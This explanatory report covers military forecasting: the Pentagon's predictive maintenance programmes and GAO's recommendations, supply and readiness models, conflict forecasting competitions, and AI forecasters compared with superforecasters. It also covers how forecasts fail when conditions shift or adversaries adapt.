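The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. In 2007 it told each service to put one office in charge of the work, to fund it, and to use prediction wherever feasible and worthwhile. GAO reported in December 2022 that the department was spending nearly $90 billion a year to maintain weapon systems, so the possible savings were large.

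By then the services had many pilot projects but made little routine use of prediction. The Army had begun putting sensors on the AH-64 Apache helicopter in 2005 and had since equipped all its Apaches and UH-60 Black Hawks. But it did not regularly use forecasts to replace parts or postpone scheduled work on any aircraft, and some Army officials still regarded the method as somewhat experimental. The Navy and Marine Corps used prediction on the F/A-18 fighter, mainly for safety, but also did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. The Navy had tested how a crew responded to predictive prompts on only one ship, the destroyer USS Mason.

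The DoD Inspector General planned to audit whether predictive maintenance was meeting its goals for cost and availability. During planning, the auditors learned that no service had fully implemented it on any weapon system, so they examined how far implementation had progressed instead.

Part of the difficulty was persuading mechanics to act on predictions. In the first trial on the USS Mason, the crew ignored the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. In a second trial, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on the prompts more often. Air Force officials told the Inspector General that mechanics were uncomfortable removing working parts because a computer predicted they would fail. Their discomfort is understandable if most of those parts would have lasted.

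The supply system was also designed for broken parts. It had no standard code for a part removed because of a forecast, so a depot receiving a working pump could not easily tell that it was likely to fail soon. Units also had reason to be cautious because the services set the number of mechanics partly by recorded maintenance hours. A unit that saved hours could lose staff while it still had a backlog. The services had introduced temporary exemptions to prevent this.

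### What the services say they have saved

GAO collected examples of success from every service. The figures are the services' own.

| Equipment | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Army UH-60 Black Hawk | $215 million in costs avoided over six years; parts costs down 16% |
| Army CH-47 Chinook | $24 million in costs avoided; parts costs down 23% |
| About 2,500 Army wheeled vehicles | $24 million in costs avoided over six years |
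| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | After 18 months, down time 32% lower, maintenance hours 69% lower, availability 6% higher |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | An estimated 29 emergency landings avoided; $100 million in costs avoided over five years |
| About 400 Navy F/A-18s and related aircraft | $110 million in costs avoided since 2019 |
| Eight Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft | 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance and $1.2 million avoided in under two years |
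| Ten Air Force B-1 bombers | $5 million saved in two years |

A "cost avoided" is an estimate of what the bill would otherwise have been, minus the actual bill, so it depends heavily on the estimate. The Army also reported freeing 5,324 maintenance hours on the Black Hawk and 6,237 on the Chinook, which works out to about $40,000 avoided per hour freed on the Black Hawk and under $4,000 on the Chinook. Most of the Black Hawk figure must therefore come from something other than labour, presumably parts and damage that the Army believes it prevented. In the Marine Corps figures, maintenance hours fell by 69% but availability rose by only 6%, so hours saved are a poor guide to how many vehicles are ready for use.

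Pilots of the F/A-18 and related aircraft sometimes suffer physiological episodes, in which lack of oxygen, a loss of cabin pressure or something similar impairs them. Episodes rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017. In 2019 the Navy introduced a tool that flags deteriorating components, and the Navy reports that episodes then fell by about 80%. The tool may well have helped, but some of the fall may be regression to the mean after the steep rise, or the effect of other fixes.

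The most convincing cases are those in which someone could inspect the part. Sensors on an Apache detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and an Army commander said that finding it may have saved two lives. Crews on H-1 helicopters found cracked and contaminated bearings, and a contractor located a shorted wire in a B-1 after mechanics had failed to find it. The damage already existed in each case, so finding it was closer to diagnosis than to forecasting. These cases are good evidence that sensors find hidden damage, but weaker evidence that a model can predict which sound part will fail next month. Once a part has been replaced, no one can observe whether it would have failed.

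Commercial operators also report good results. GAO cites one airline's claim that more than 95% of its predictive prompts are valid, and trucking companies' claims of 20% fewer roadside breakdowns. These figures also come from the industry. The 95% figure, even if accurate, does not measure how many failures occur without a prompt.

Army aviation officials told GAO that they were confident of the benefits of predictive maintenance but lacked the metrics and historical data to show cause and effect. A randomized trial would be fairly easy to run. A unit could act on the model's alerts for a randomly chosen half of its trucks and maintain the other half as usual, excluding parts whose failure could endanger the crew. Suppose 12% of trucks break down each month and the Army wants to know whether prediction cuts this to 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance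 level, the trial would need about 1,630 truck-months in each group, or fewer than 300 trucks in total over one year.

### Sixteen recommendations

GAO made the same four recommendations to each of four services, 16 in total. By January 2026, it had closed nine as implemented, and seven remained open.

| | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one organisation in charge | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
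| Write a full implementation plan | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Set measurable goals and metrics | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
| Monitor and report results | Open | Open | Closed | Open |

The services have mostly finished organising and planning, but only the Navy has satisfied GAO on measurement. It now tracks scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures, and in April 2025 it issued guidance for annual reporting. Its earlier pilots set targets for the shares of reactive and predictive work, which were worse measures because a unit could raise its predictive share by replacing more healthy parts. GAO's closure of its recommendation means that the Navy has a system for measuring results, but it doesn't show that the results are good.

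The Army said it might develop its metrics in 2027, when it also expected its first formal predictive maintenance programmes. The Air Force expected to finish its metrics by December 2025 and its reporting procedures by June 2026, but as of January it had not told GAO whether it had met the December date. The Marine Corps was relying on pilot studies that should have ended in 2024.

Army Sustainment's *Army Maintenance Modernization* (2026) describes Griffin, an Army project that searches sensor and repair data from aircraft for patterns that precede a failure. Lieutenant General Michelle Donahue, the Army's senior logistics staff officer, writes that the project's goal is higher aircraft availability. She also writes that the Army is starting to service equipment based on use rather than the calendar, because its chief of staff is concerned that soldiers service it too often. This change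 may save a lot of work without any prediction. Counting the miles a truck has driven is much simpler than forecasting when it will fail.

In Military.com's *How AI Is Helping the Military Predict Failures*, an executive of Virtualitics, which sells analytics software to defence agencies, says that early programmes have produced measurable improvements, including significant time savings. Outsiders cannot check this claim because detailed figures for the armed services are not public.

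Overall readiness figures do not show a large effect from prediction. *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026), GAO's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reported that 25 of 27 Army and Air Force aircraft types missed their fiscal year 2024 goals for the share of time they could fly at least one of their missions. The CH-47F Chinook missed its goal every year from 2015 to 2024, although the Chinook fleet is one of the Army's examples of success. It might have done worse without prediction, but officials blamed some of its problems on a shortage of depot mechanics, and accurate forecasts do not by themselves fix shortages of mechanics or parts.

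### Fuel, ammunition and spare parts

Forecasts of supply ask how much a unit will need rather than which machine will fail. Fuel is the simplest case:

Fuel needed = number of vehicles × hours of running × litres per hour

Sixty vehicles that each burn 50 litres of fuel an hour need 24,000 litres to run for 8 hours. If the estimated consumption rate is 5% too low, the unit needs another 1,200 litres. If the battle moves and the vehicles run for 14 hours, it needs another 18,000. Better engine data therefore help only a little when the staff don't know what the unit will be doing. Ammunition use is harder to predict than fuel use because it also depends on what the enemy does.

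Planners can add up the failure risks of individual machines to estimate how many spare parts they will need on average. If 50 trucks each have an 8% chance of needing a new pump this month, the expected number is four, but a unit that stocks four has a 37% chance of running short, even if every probability is right. Seven pumps would be enough about 96% of the time. The right stock, like the replacement threshold, depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If s is the harm from being one pump short and e is the harm from having one left over, the unit should add pumps until the chance of having enough reaches s/(s + e). If a shortage is 19 times as bad as a surplus, the target is 95%, so the unit should stock seven. These figures assume that the trucks fail independently. A dust storm that damages many pumps at once would require a larger stock.

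American soldiers who write about supply forecasting mostly complain about the data. *Army Sustainment Enterprise's Delayed Approach to Data Modernization* (2025) is by Platz and Smith, a support battalion's commander and a brigade's data officer. They report that the Army records maintenance and spare parts uniformly, down to the individual vehicle, and that units have used these records to predict equipment readiness. But fuel, water and ammunition have no central database, and two brigades may record their fuel use in different formats. The Army runs more than 15 large training exercises a year at its combat training centres and collects consumption data for each unit, yet every new unit starts its projections from scratch.

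Platz and Smith want commanders to see supply forecasts up to 96 hours ahead. Units now email status reports up the chain of command, and headquarters work from figures that are one or two days old. That delay can use up half of a 96-hour forecast before anyone reads it. Below division level, Army units have no data analysts and little analytical software beyond spreadsheets. Major General Mark Simerly, who then headed the Army's logistics training command, warned in the U.S. Army's article on predictive logistics that AI tools would give flawed results without accurate data.

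Other Army writers are more optimistic about forecasting. *Battlefield Algorithm* (DeJesus, 2025) argues that planners could use corporate methods to anticipate needs for ammunition, fuel and medical supplies and to reroute deliveries around enemy attacks. *Data-Driven Sustainment* (Collins, 2026) points to airlines and carmakers and says that the Army underuses much of the data it already has. Both papers argue by analogy with business and offer no measured military results. The analogy is reasonable for spare parts in peacetime, when next month's demand usually resembles last month's. It is much weaker for a war in which an enemy is trying to destroy the supplies, and data from training exercises only partly reflect those conditions.

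### What a deployment does to later readiness

The Pentagon has also tried to forecast how today's deployments will affect the condition of its forces years later. Defense One's *Data and DOD's pivot from 'fight tonight'* (2021) reported that the Pentagon was working with the Marine Corps on the Readiness Decision Impact Model, which is meant to predict, for example, how extending a squadron's deployment now would affect its maintenance in two years.

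*New data model predicts how deployments affect future readiness* (Military Times, 2022) describes a Defense Department model meant to estimate those effects in minutes, when staff could take weeks to gather the information from hundreds of databases. The department could generally predict effects on readiness within the current budget year but had no algorithm for the knock-on effects after that. Kimberly Jackson, then the official responsible for force readiness, planned to start with aviation maintenance and have that part ready by spring 2023. She hoped to add personnel and training later, although the quality of training varies so much that it is hard to measure. She expected leaders to still make the final decision. If they extended a deployment despite the model's estimate, it could at least show them what repairs and training they would need to catch up on.

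Military Times reported the model's speed but not its accuracy. Accuracy would be much harder to establish here than for forecasts of truck breakdowns, because each of the model's forecasts can be checked only after two years and there are far fewer squadrons than trucks. RAND's *Risk Management of Strategic Readiness* found that the Pentagon had plenty of readiness data but struggled to turn them into timely assessments, partly because of doubts about the data's quality.

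The model also has to predict what would happen under each of two decisions, but leaders will make only one of them. Extended deployments can look harmless in past records if commanders chose their best-maintained squadrons to stay longer. Without the extension, those squadrons should have been in better condition two years later than squadrons that came home on time. If the records show both groups in the same condition, the extension may have done harm. To estimate its effect, analysts would need to compare squadrons that were in similar condition before anyone decided which ones would stay.

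## How well can war and enemy action be forecast?

Forecasters of war have much less data than forecasters of truck breakdowns. The world has fewer than 200 countries, most of them have no war in a given month, and governments and armed groups often hide their plans. Most published tests come from universities, some with government funding. The models tested are fairly good at showing where existing violence will continue but poor at warning of a war in a place that has been peaceful.

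### How a conflict model works

Conflict models start from event data, which are records of individual clashes drawn mostly from news reports. Each record gives a date, a place, the parties and usually an estimate of the deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden keeps one of the best-known collections. Modellers add up the events by place and time, so one row of their table might cover Mali in March 2020. For more local forecasts, they divide the map into squares of half a degree, about 55 km across at the equator, and use one row per square per month.

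Each row also contains predictors such as population, climate and natural resources. The most useful is usually lagged violence, meaning the number of deaths in the same place in earlier months. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that wars tend to continue or recur, and that recent deaths also reflect local causes nobody has measured. Conditions such as poverty may raise the risk of war, but they change too slowly to indicate which month fighting will start. Current systems are therefore much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out.

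A model trained on event data learns to predict reported violence. A district that journalists can't reach may look peaceful in the records even when there is fighting there.

Some models output the probability that anyone will be killed, and others output an expected number of deaths. An expected number doesn't show how likely a large death toll is, which can be what a planner most needs to know. A place with a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none has an expected 1.2 deaths, and so does a place with an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two. Newer models therefore give a probability for each possible death toll.

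Mittermaier and colleagues, who are mostly at the German armed forces' university in Munich, build the distribution in two steps. One model estimates the chance of any deaths in a square. A second model, trained only on squares and months with deaths, estimates how many there would be if there were any. The forecast consists of 1,000 values. If the first model gives a 20% chance of deaths, 800 of those values are zeros and 200 come from the second model.

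They also had to keep events after the data cut-off out of the training data. To forecast December 2018 from data that ended in October 2017, the model had to predict 14 months ahead. It could learn only from rows up to August 2016, because the outcomes for later rows came after October 2017.

### ICEWS and its accuracy

DARPA launched the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2008. In the first phase, several teams competed to predict political crises in historical data. Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories won by combining six modelling systems, including logistic regressions, computer simulations of rival political groups and models of how events in one place affect another. Lockheed Martin then maintained the system while the US military commands for Latin America and the Pacific tested it.

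The accuracy usually quoted for ICEWS is above 80%. This is the share of cases in which its forecast matched the record of whether a country had a certain kind of crisis, such as a rebellion, in a given period. A very simple rule can be more accurate.

Suppose 25 of 190 countries are at war this month, and next month one of those wars ends and a new one begins elsewhere. A rule that predicts no change in any country would be right for 188 of the 190, or 99%, and would identify 24 of next month's 25 wars. The one war it misses is the new one, which commanders most wanted to know about. To judge a model's score of, say, 80%, a buyer would need to know how the no-change rule scored on the same cases and how the model did on countries that were at peace. Teams that test models on past events also know roughly how those years turned out, which can influence their choice of variables.

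### The VIEWS competitions

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has run two public competitions that allow a fairer comparison. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the models scored worse on common measures than a rule that always predicted no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of violence in places that had been peaceful.

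For the second competition, 13 teams submitted 24 models that forecast deaths in conflicts involving a state. Their forecasts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025 were due by late June 2024 and used data up to April 2024. The teams also made forecasts for the years 2018 to 2023 from the data available before each year began. The forecasts for past years give more cases to score, and those for July 2024 to June 2025 test the models on events that no team could have fitted them to.

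The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths, and y is the actual number. The term 1[x ≥ y] equals 0 when x is below the actual number and 1 when x is at or above it. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a single number, the score is the size of the error.

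Rare events make this score hard to improve. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of a clash that kills 100 people and a 99% chance of no deaths. A forecaster who states exactly those chances scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 98.01 if the clash occurs, for an average of 0.99. A forecaster who is certain there will be no deaths scores 0 or 100, for an average of 1.00. Knowing the exact risk therefore improves the average score by only 1%.

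Hegre and colleagues scored four simple rules at the country level, and their results show how much depends on the year:

| CRPS by rule | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 87.3 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Same as the last month with data | 20.2 | 9.5 | 23.7 | 85.6 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Drawn from the country's last 12 months | 14.5 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 76.9 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
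| Drawn from the whole world's last 20 years | 23.6 | 22.5 | 31.4 | 86.6 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

A country's last 12 months were the best guide in every year except 2022. The best rule that year was one that gave every country nearly the same forecast, because nothing in Ukraine's recent history resembled the Russian invasion. The huge error in 2023 came from assuming that the violence of October 2022 would continue. The likely cause is Ethiopia, where a very deadly war was under way in October and the two sides signed a truce in November. So a forecast based on recent violence can fail when a war ends as well as when one begins.

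A few wars also dominate any average based on deaths. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 77 countries with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths, more than three times as many as Israel and Palestine, the next highest. A model that is wrong about one large war can score badly even if it is right almost everywhere else.

For individual map squares, a forecast of no deaths anywhere is even harder to beat, because in an average month about 99% of squares have none. That forecast averaged 0.45 over the six years, the same as one based on the last 12 months in each square and its neighbours.

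Mittermaier and colleagues entered the competition at this level. In forecasts up to a year ahead, their models consistently beat benchmarks based on conflict history, but by small margins. To find out whether the margins mattered, they scored simulated forecasts of varying quality and found that small differences in score corresponded to sizable differences in quality, as the 1% example would suggest. When they ranked the models country by country, theirs clearly beat the benchmarks in countries and years with violence, while the ranking method favoured the benchmarks where there was none. A humanitarian agency planning for an existing war should therefore probably prefer the new models, but an intelligence staff watching a peaceful border has less reason to use them.

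Models seem better at predicting whether any violence will occur than how many people will die. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares the 2020 VIEWS model and a neural network called HydraNet with a rule that predicts no change. Both models beat the rule by a wide margin on most measures, though the rule remained competitive on the Brier score. HydraNet used only the pattern of past violence, with no political or economic data, yet it was better than VIEWS at ranking the places where violence occurred near the top of its list. Much of such models' predictive ability therefore seems to come from data on where people are already fighting.

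A forecast can be too broad to guide a patrol. For the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with ShapeFinder, a model that finds past sequences of deaths with a similar shape and averages what followed them. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, and ShapeFinder predicted that many in 8 squares. Seven squares had more than seven deaths. The VIEWS map was close to a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. This is one example from a paper that promotes ShapeFinder, and predicting nearly the right number of squares doesn't prove that the model chose the right ones.

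### What remained after correcting the civil-war studies

Several political scientists had reported that complex machine learning predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression did. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, re-examined that research in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). They tried to reproduce the results of four papers, all from top-ten journals in political science and international relations, and found data leakage in every one. Data leakage here means the use of information that a forecaster would not have had at the time.

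Leakage can enter civil-war data through missing values. Many poor countries publish no economic figures for some years, so researchers use software to fill the gaps with plausible numbers. If the software uses the whole table, including the column that records whether a war broke out, it can fill in a low growth figure for a country where a war began, because growth is usually low when wars begin. The model then predicts that war from a figure partly derived from the war itself. A complex model can exploit such traces more fully than a simple one, which makes it look like the better forecaster. To prevent this, researchers have to fill the gaps in the test years using only what they could have known beforehand.

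Once Kapoor and Narayanan had corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression, a method that political scientists had used for decades. The uncertainty around every model's performance was large. The corrected results remove the main evidence for paying more for a complicated model that fewer people can check. They don't show that civil wars are unpredictable, since logistic regression may have some predictive skill. Competition results from Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that complex models can improve forecasts, but the team compared its models with simple rules about past violence, not with logistic regression.

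### The intelligence community's tournament

Human forecasters can use information that isn't in any dataset. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament to find out how accurate they could be. Research teams collected probabilities from volunteers on questions about world politics, such as whether a certain leader would lose office by a certain date, and IARPA scored these forecasts with a version of the Brier score.

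The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them in probability and put the best 2% each year into teams of "superforecasters". Its statisticians averaged the individual forecasts and often moved the result further from 50%, because people who each reach 70% from different evidence would be more confident if they pooled it. One formula for this adjustment, p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), turns 70% into 84%. The formula gives too extreme a forecast if everyone relied on the same evidence, such as a single newspaper article.

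According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. This is good evidence that some people are skilled at political forecasting. But questions in forecasting tournaments need a deadline and an answer everyone can check, and a general's most important questions often have neither.

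### Ukraine in 2022

In the months before February 2022, American and British officials warned publicly that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Satellite images showed troops near the border, and Western governments said they also had intelligence about Russia's plans. Because the force was already in place, part of the task was to classify present facts. Officials also had to forecast whether Vladimir Putin would use that force, and they correctly predicted that he would.

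American forecasts of the war itself were much worse. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russia never captured the city. In March, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, told senators that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. Morale doesn't show up in satellite images the way tanks do, and the Ukrainian army had never faced an attack on this scale.

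French intelligence made nearly the opposite mistake. General Thierry Burkhard, then chief of the French defence staff, said after the invasion that his country's analysts had thought it unlikely because conquering Ukraine would do Russia so much harm. They seem to have been closer to the truth about the harm but wrong about the decision, presumably because Putin expected an easier victory. To forecast an attack, analysts need to estimate what the attacker expects to happen, even if the attacker is wrong.

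### Language models catch up with superforecasters

In the past two years, large language models have become competitive with human forecasters. They use news and data about each question and can produce a written explanation of their reasoning.

Developers often test their systems on old questions, which makes leakage a particular risk because the answers may already be in a model's training data. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoids this by using only questions whose answers nobody knows when the models submit their forecasts. In its first results, the best models did worse than superforecasters.

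Humans still forecast better than AI in February 2026, according to the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026), which projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the test it runs. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants.

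Many of the best forecasting systems come from small firms, such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, that build on other companies' language models. One technique is to have models from different companies research parts of a question and then debate the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind these specialised systems.

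Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author has worked with Preseen, explains that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable". It also compares the tournament successes to exhibition results, because the Cup is not a strict head-to-head contest. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that one Metaculus series had only 48 questions on which to compare AI with humans. If the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average gap over 48 questions has a standard error of 0.2/√48, or about 0.03. A real advantage of that size could easily go unnoticed.

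Still, several results from 2026 support the same conclusion, and it is no longer reasonable to assume that the best humans are better at questions of this kind. Whether the skill carries over to military questions is much less certain.

### How far public questions resemble military ones

Some public forecasting questions have little to do with war. *AIA Forecaster* criticizes ForecastBench for asking about chess players' ratings and a Metaculus series for asking about podcast rankings. Other questions are closer to an intelligence officer's work. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions forecasts about the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz. It also reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, but doesn't specify on what.

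Military questions probably differ from public forecasting questions more in the information available than in topic. Telling the Future attributes much of the AI systems' success to their capacity for research. A model can do work in half an hour that would take the author a week, and for one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This capacity helps a lot when the evidence is public and scattered across thousands of pages, but less when the question is whether the battalion across the river will attack on Thursday, because the few people who know are trying to keep it secret. An army could give a language model its classified reports, but a good score on public questions wouldn't show how well the model handled those reports.

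Commanders also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely an attack on the airfield would be if they moved its air defences to the port. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts its author interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better test.

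Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a commander about whether a measure works. Armies put extra guards on the bases they expect an enemy to attack, so well-guarded bases may be attacked more often than others even if the guards prevent some attacks. Extended deployments can look harmless in past records for the same reason.

### Warnings a few days ahead

Many military warning systems forecast over a shorter period, when an attacker's preparations may already be visible. *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024) describes an AI system that intelligence staff of the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan built with commercial experts in 2019 and 2020. Spahr writes that the system helped predict insurgent attacks, and partly credits a command open to new ideas and an unusually talented team. Another headquarters might therefore not get the same results from the same software. The end of the war cut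 the project short.

General Glen VanHerck, then commander of US Northern Command, made the broader claim that a combination of AI, cloud computing and sensors could let the Pentagon predict events "days in advance", according to Engadget's *Pentagon believes its precognitive AI can predict events 'days in advance'*. The system looks for changes in incoming data, such as satellite images of a rival's submarines. Noticing that a crew is preparing to sail is valuable, but it is much easier than predicting a decision the rival has not yet made, so a test should report results for the two tasks separately.

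The Virtual Anticipation Network, a $3.3 million project for US Army intelligence and US European Command, has a harder target. IWTSD's *Featured Projects*, a page from the Pentagon's directorate for irregular-warfare technology, says the software looks for anomalies in unstructured data to forecast "gray zone" activity, meaning hostile acts that are hard to detect and fall short of open war. Testers would have to define such acts before seeing the warnings. Otherwise, they could count almost any suspicious incident as a success.

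In April 2026, Project SAURON won a team award for defence intelligence from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence. Its 13 members came from Army intelligence, DARPA, the Office of the Secretary of War and the companies Seerist and Accenture. AFCEA (2026) says the team developed a system that uses generative AI and predictive analytics to forecast threats "up to a week before potential flashpoints". AFCEA praises the system's "enduring, enterprise-wide impact" but does not report how many warnings were correct, how many were false alarms or how many events the system missed. A panel from industry, government and academia chose the winners, but the award does not establish how accurate the forecasts are. The Army may have unreleased test results.

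"Up to a week" is a maximum, so it would be true even if one warning came seven days ahead and all the others came an hour before the event. It also leaves out false alarms. If an army has 50 bases and an enemy attacks two of them each week, a system that warns every base every Monday will catch every attack, some nearly a week ahead, but 48 of its 50 warnings will be false. A list of the ten bases attacked most often in the past month might be far more useful and would need no AI. To show that SAURON does better than such a list, the Army could record both sets of warnings before each week begins and publish how many attacks each set caught with the same number of warnings.

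## Why do predictions fail when conditions change or people act on them?

A model can pass a fair test and still fail in use. Conditions may change, for example when a model built on truck records from one country is used for a war in another. An enemy may work out which patterns the model uses and behave differently. Or a unit may act on a forecast and so change the outcome. All three can make forecasts wrong, but they need different remedies. Retraining on new data can correct a model for trucks in new terrain, but it can make a model worse if the data reflect the effects of the unit's own repairs.

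### New terrain and new units

Distribution shift means that the conditions in which people use a model differ from those in its training data. Armies are especially exposed to it because most of their records come from peacetime, exercises or an earlier war.

In the exercise Grajales describes, his staff were forecasting each day's fuel use with a moving average, which is the average of the last few days' use, when armoured units joined and fuel use jumped. Suppose a force burns 30,000 litres a day until armoured units arrive and raise this to 60,000. A three-day average forecasts 30,000 for the day they arrive, 40,000 for the second day and 50,000 for the third, and reaches 60,000 only on the fourth. By then the commander may have reorganised the force again.

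In such a case, each tank burns as much fuel as before, and only the mix of vehicles has changed. A model that multiplies the number of each vehicle type by its usual consumption would still work if someone entered the new vehicle counts. It would not work if the tanks moved from a dry training ground to deep mud and each began to burn more fuel per hour. The staff would then need new consumption data, which they could collect only after the move.

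Losses in battle can shift too. In another exercise, Grajales writes, the enemy destroyed Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles faster than planners had expected but left Paladin howitzers and Apache helicopters untouched. Planners using a parts forecast based on even losses would have sent many of the spares to the wrong units.

There are few public measurements of how much accuracy military models lose in this way. In a civilian example, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of police patrols in Baltimore using real crime records. It compared PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, with two simpler maps of past crime, one based on recent records and one on a longer history. Accuracy, measured as the share of crimes that the patrols detected, declined over the period in 75%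 of scenarios for the short-history map, 62.5% for PredPol and 37.5% for the long-history map. PredPol was the most accurate on the first day in half the scenarios, but by the last day the long-history map was the most accurate in three-quarters of them. An army that chose a model by its accuracy at delivery could therefore choose the wrong one. The simulation can't show how much of the decline came from changes in crime, because the patrols were also changing the data.

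The usual remedy is to monitor a model and retrain it when its accuracy falls. Suppose a model forecasts that 24 of a battalion's 200 trucks (12%) will break down each month, and a move to rougher ground raises the expected number to 36 (18%). If the battalion investigates whenever 34 or more trucks break down, it will catch the change in the first month about two times in three, and it will investigate needlessly in only about 2% of months when the rate is still 12%. In a company with 20 trucks, the same change would raise expected breakdowns from 2.4 to 3.6, which the company could not distinguish from bad luck. It would also have very few new breakdowns to use for retraining the model.

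Checking the inputs is faster because nobody has to wait for breakdowns. If the training records cover temperatures from −5°C to 40°C and the trucks are now at −25°C, the battalion can withdraw the model that day and return to a fixed maintenance schedule. But the check can miss a new combination of readings that are each within their tested range, or a change in something nobody recorded, such as the fuel. A strict rule would also require units to withdraw many models in the first week of a war, when commanders most want forecasts, so units need to stay in practice with the older methods.

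### Opponents who learn the rule

A forecast does not change how an engine wears out. If a manufacturer publishes the vibration level at which its gearboxes tend to fail, they will still tend to fail at that level. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern drew a similar line between natural and social events. He thought a published economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself.

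An enemy has a stronger motive than most people to make a forecast fail, and doesn't need to see the model to do it. Watching where patrols go is often enough to infer the rule that directs them.

Suppose a unit can guard one of two roads each night. Attacks succeed on the unguarded road and fail on the guarded one, and a successful attack does 3 points of damage on the main road and 1 on the side road. A model trained on past attacks might well recommend guarding the main road. If the unit does so every night, the enemy attacks the side road and does 1 point of damage each time. If the unit chooses at random, guarding the main road with probability 3/4, an attack on the main road does 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 points of damage on average, and an attack on the side road does 1 × 3/4 = 0.75. Knowing these odds doesn't help the enemy unless it can see which road is guarded before it attacks.

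Civilians adapt to models too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bank customers who change their payment patterns to get a better credit score, which makes the score a less accurate predictor of who will repay. The paper connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

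An enemy can also send false signals. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence took the final build-up for another exercise. A simple statistical rule would have encouraged the same mistake. Laplace's rule, for example, estimates the chance of an event as (times it has happened + 1) / (occasions + 2). After 20 build-ups without an attack, it puts the chance that the next one ends in an attack at 1/22, or about 5%, and each further false alarm the enemy stages lowers the estimate.

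The third method is to corrupt the data. Grossman and Goldman warn that an adversary can attack every step of machine learning, for example by poisoning training data or planting flaws in an opponent's computers before a conflict starts. Models of engine wear are open to this kind of attack too, because an enemy may be able to alter the sensor readings or the maintenance log even though it can't change how a bearing cracks.

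The same article shows how quickly opponents can respond. Russian jamming was cutting the radio link between Ukrainian drones and their operators, so in 2024 Ukraine used software that steers a drone onto a marked target without the link. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage with drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot block. The Ukrainian software recognises objects rather than forecasting events, but the speed of response matters for forecasting too. If each side needs about a year to answer the other, a model that takes a year to approve may be obsolete when it reaches the troops.

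Retraining on recent attacks helps less when the enemy adapts than when the terrain changes, because the enemy may already have changed its methods or staged some of those attacks to mislead the model. Armies can also use a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to defeat the model. The team might try to hide a real attack from the system or trigger false alarms with little effort, then report how often it succeeded. But it can test only the tricks it thinks of, so a model that passes may still fail against a new one. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have redefined terms such as "red-teaming" so loosely that a system can appear safe without meeting the standards long applied to defence equipment.

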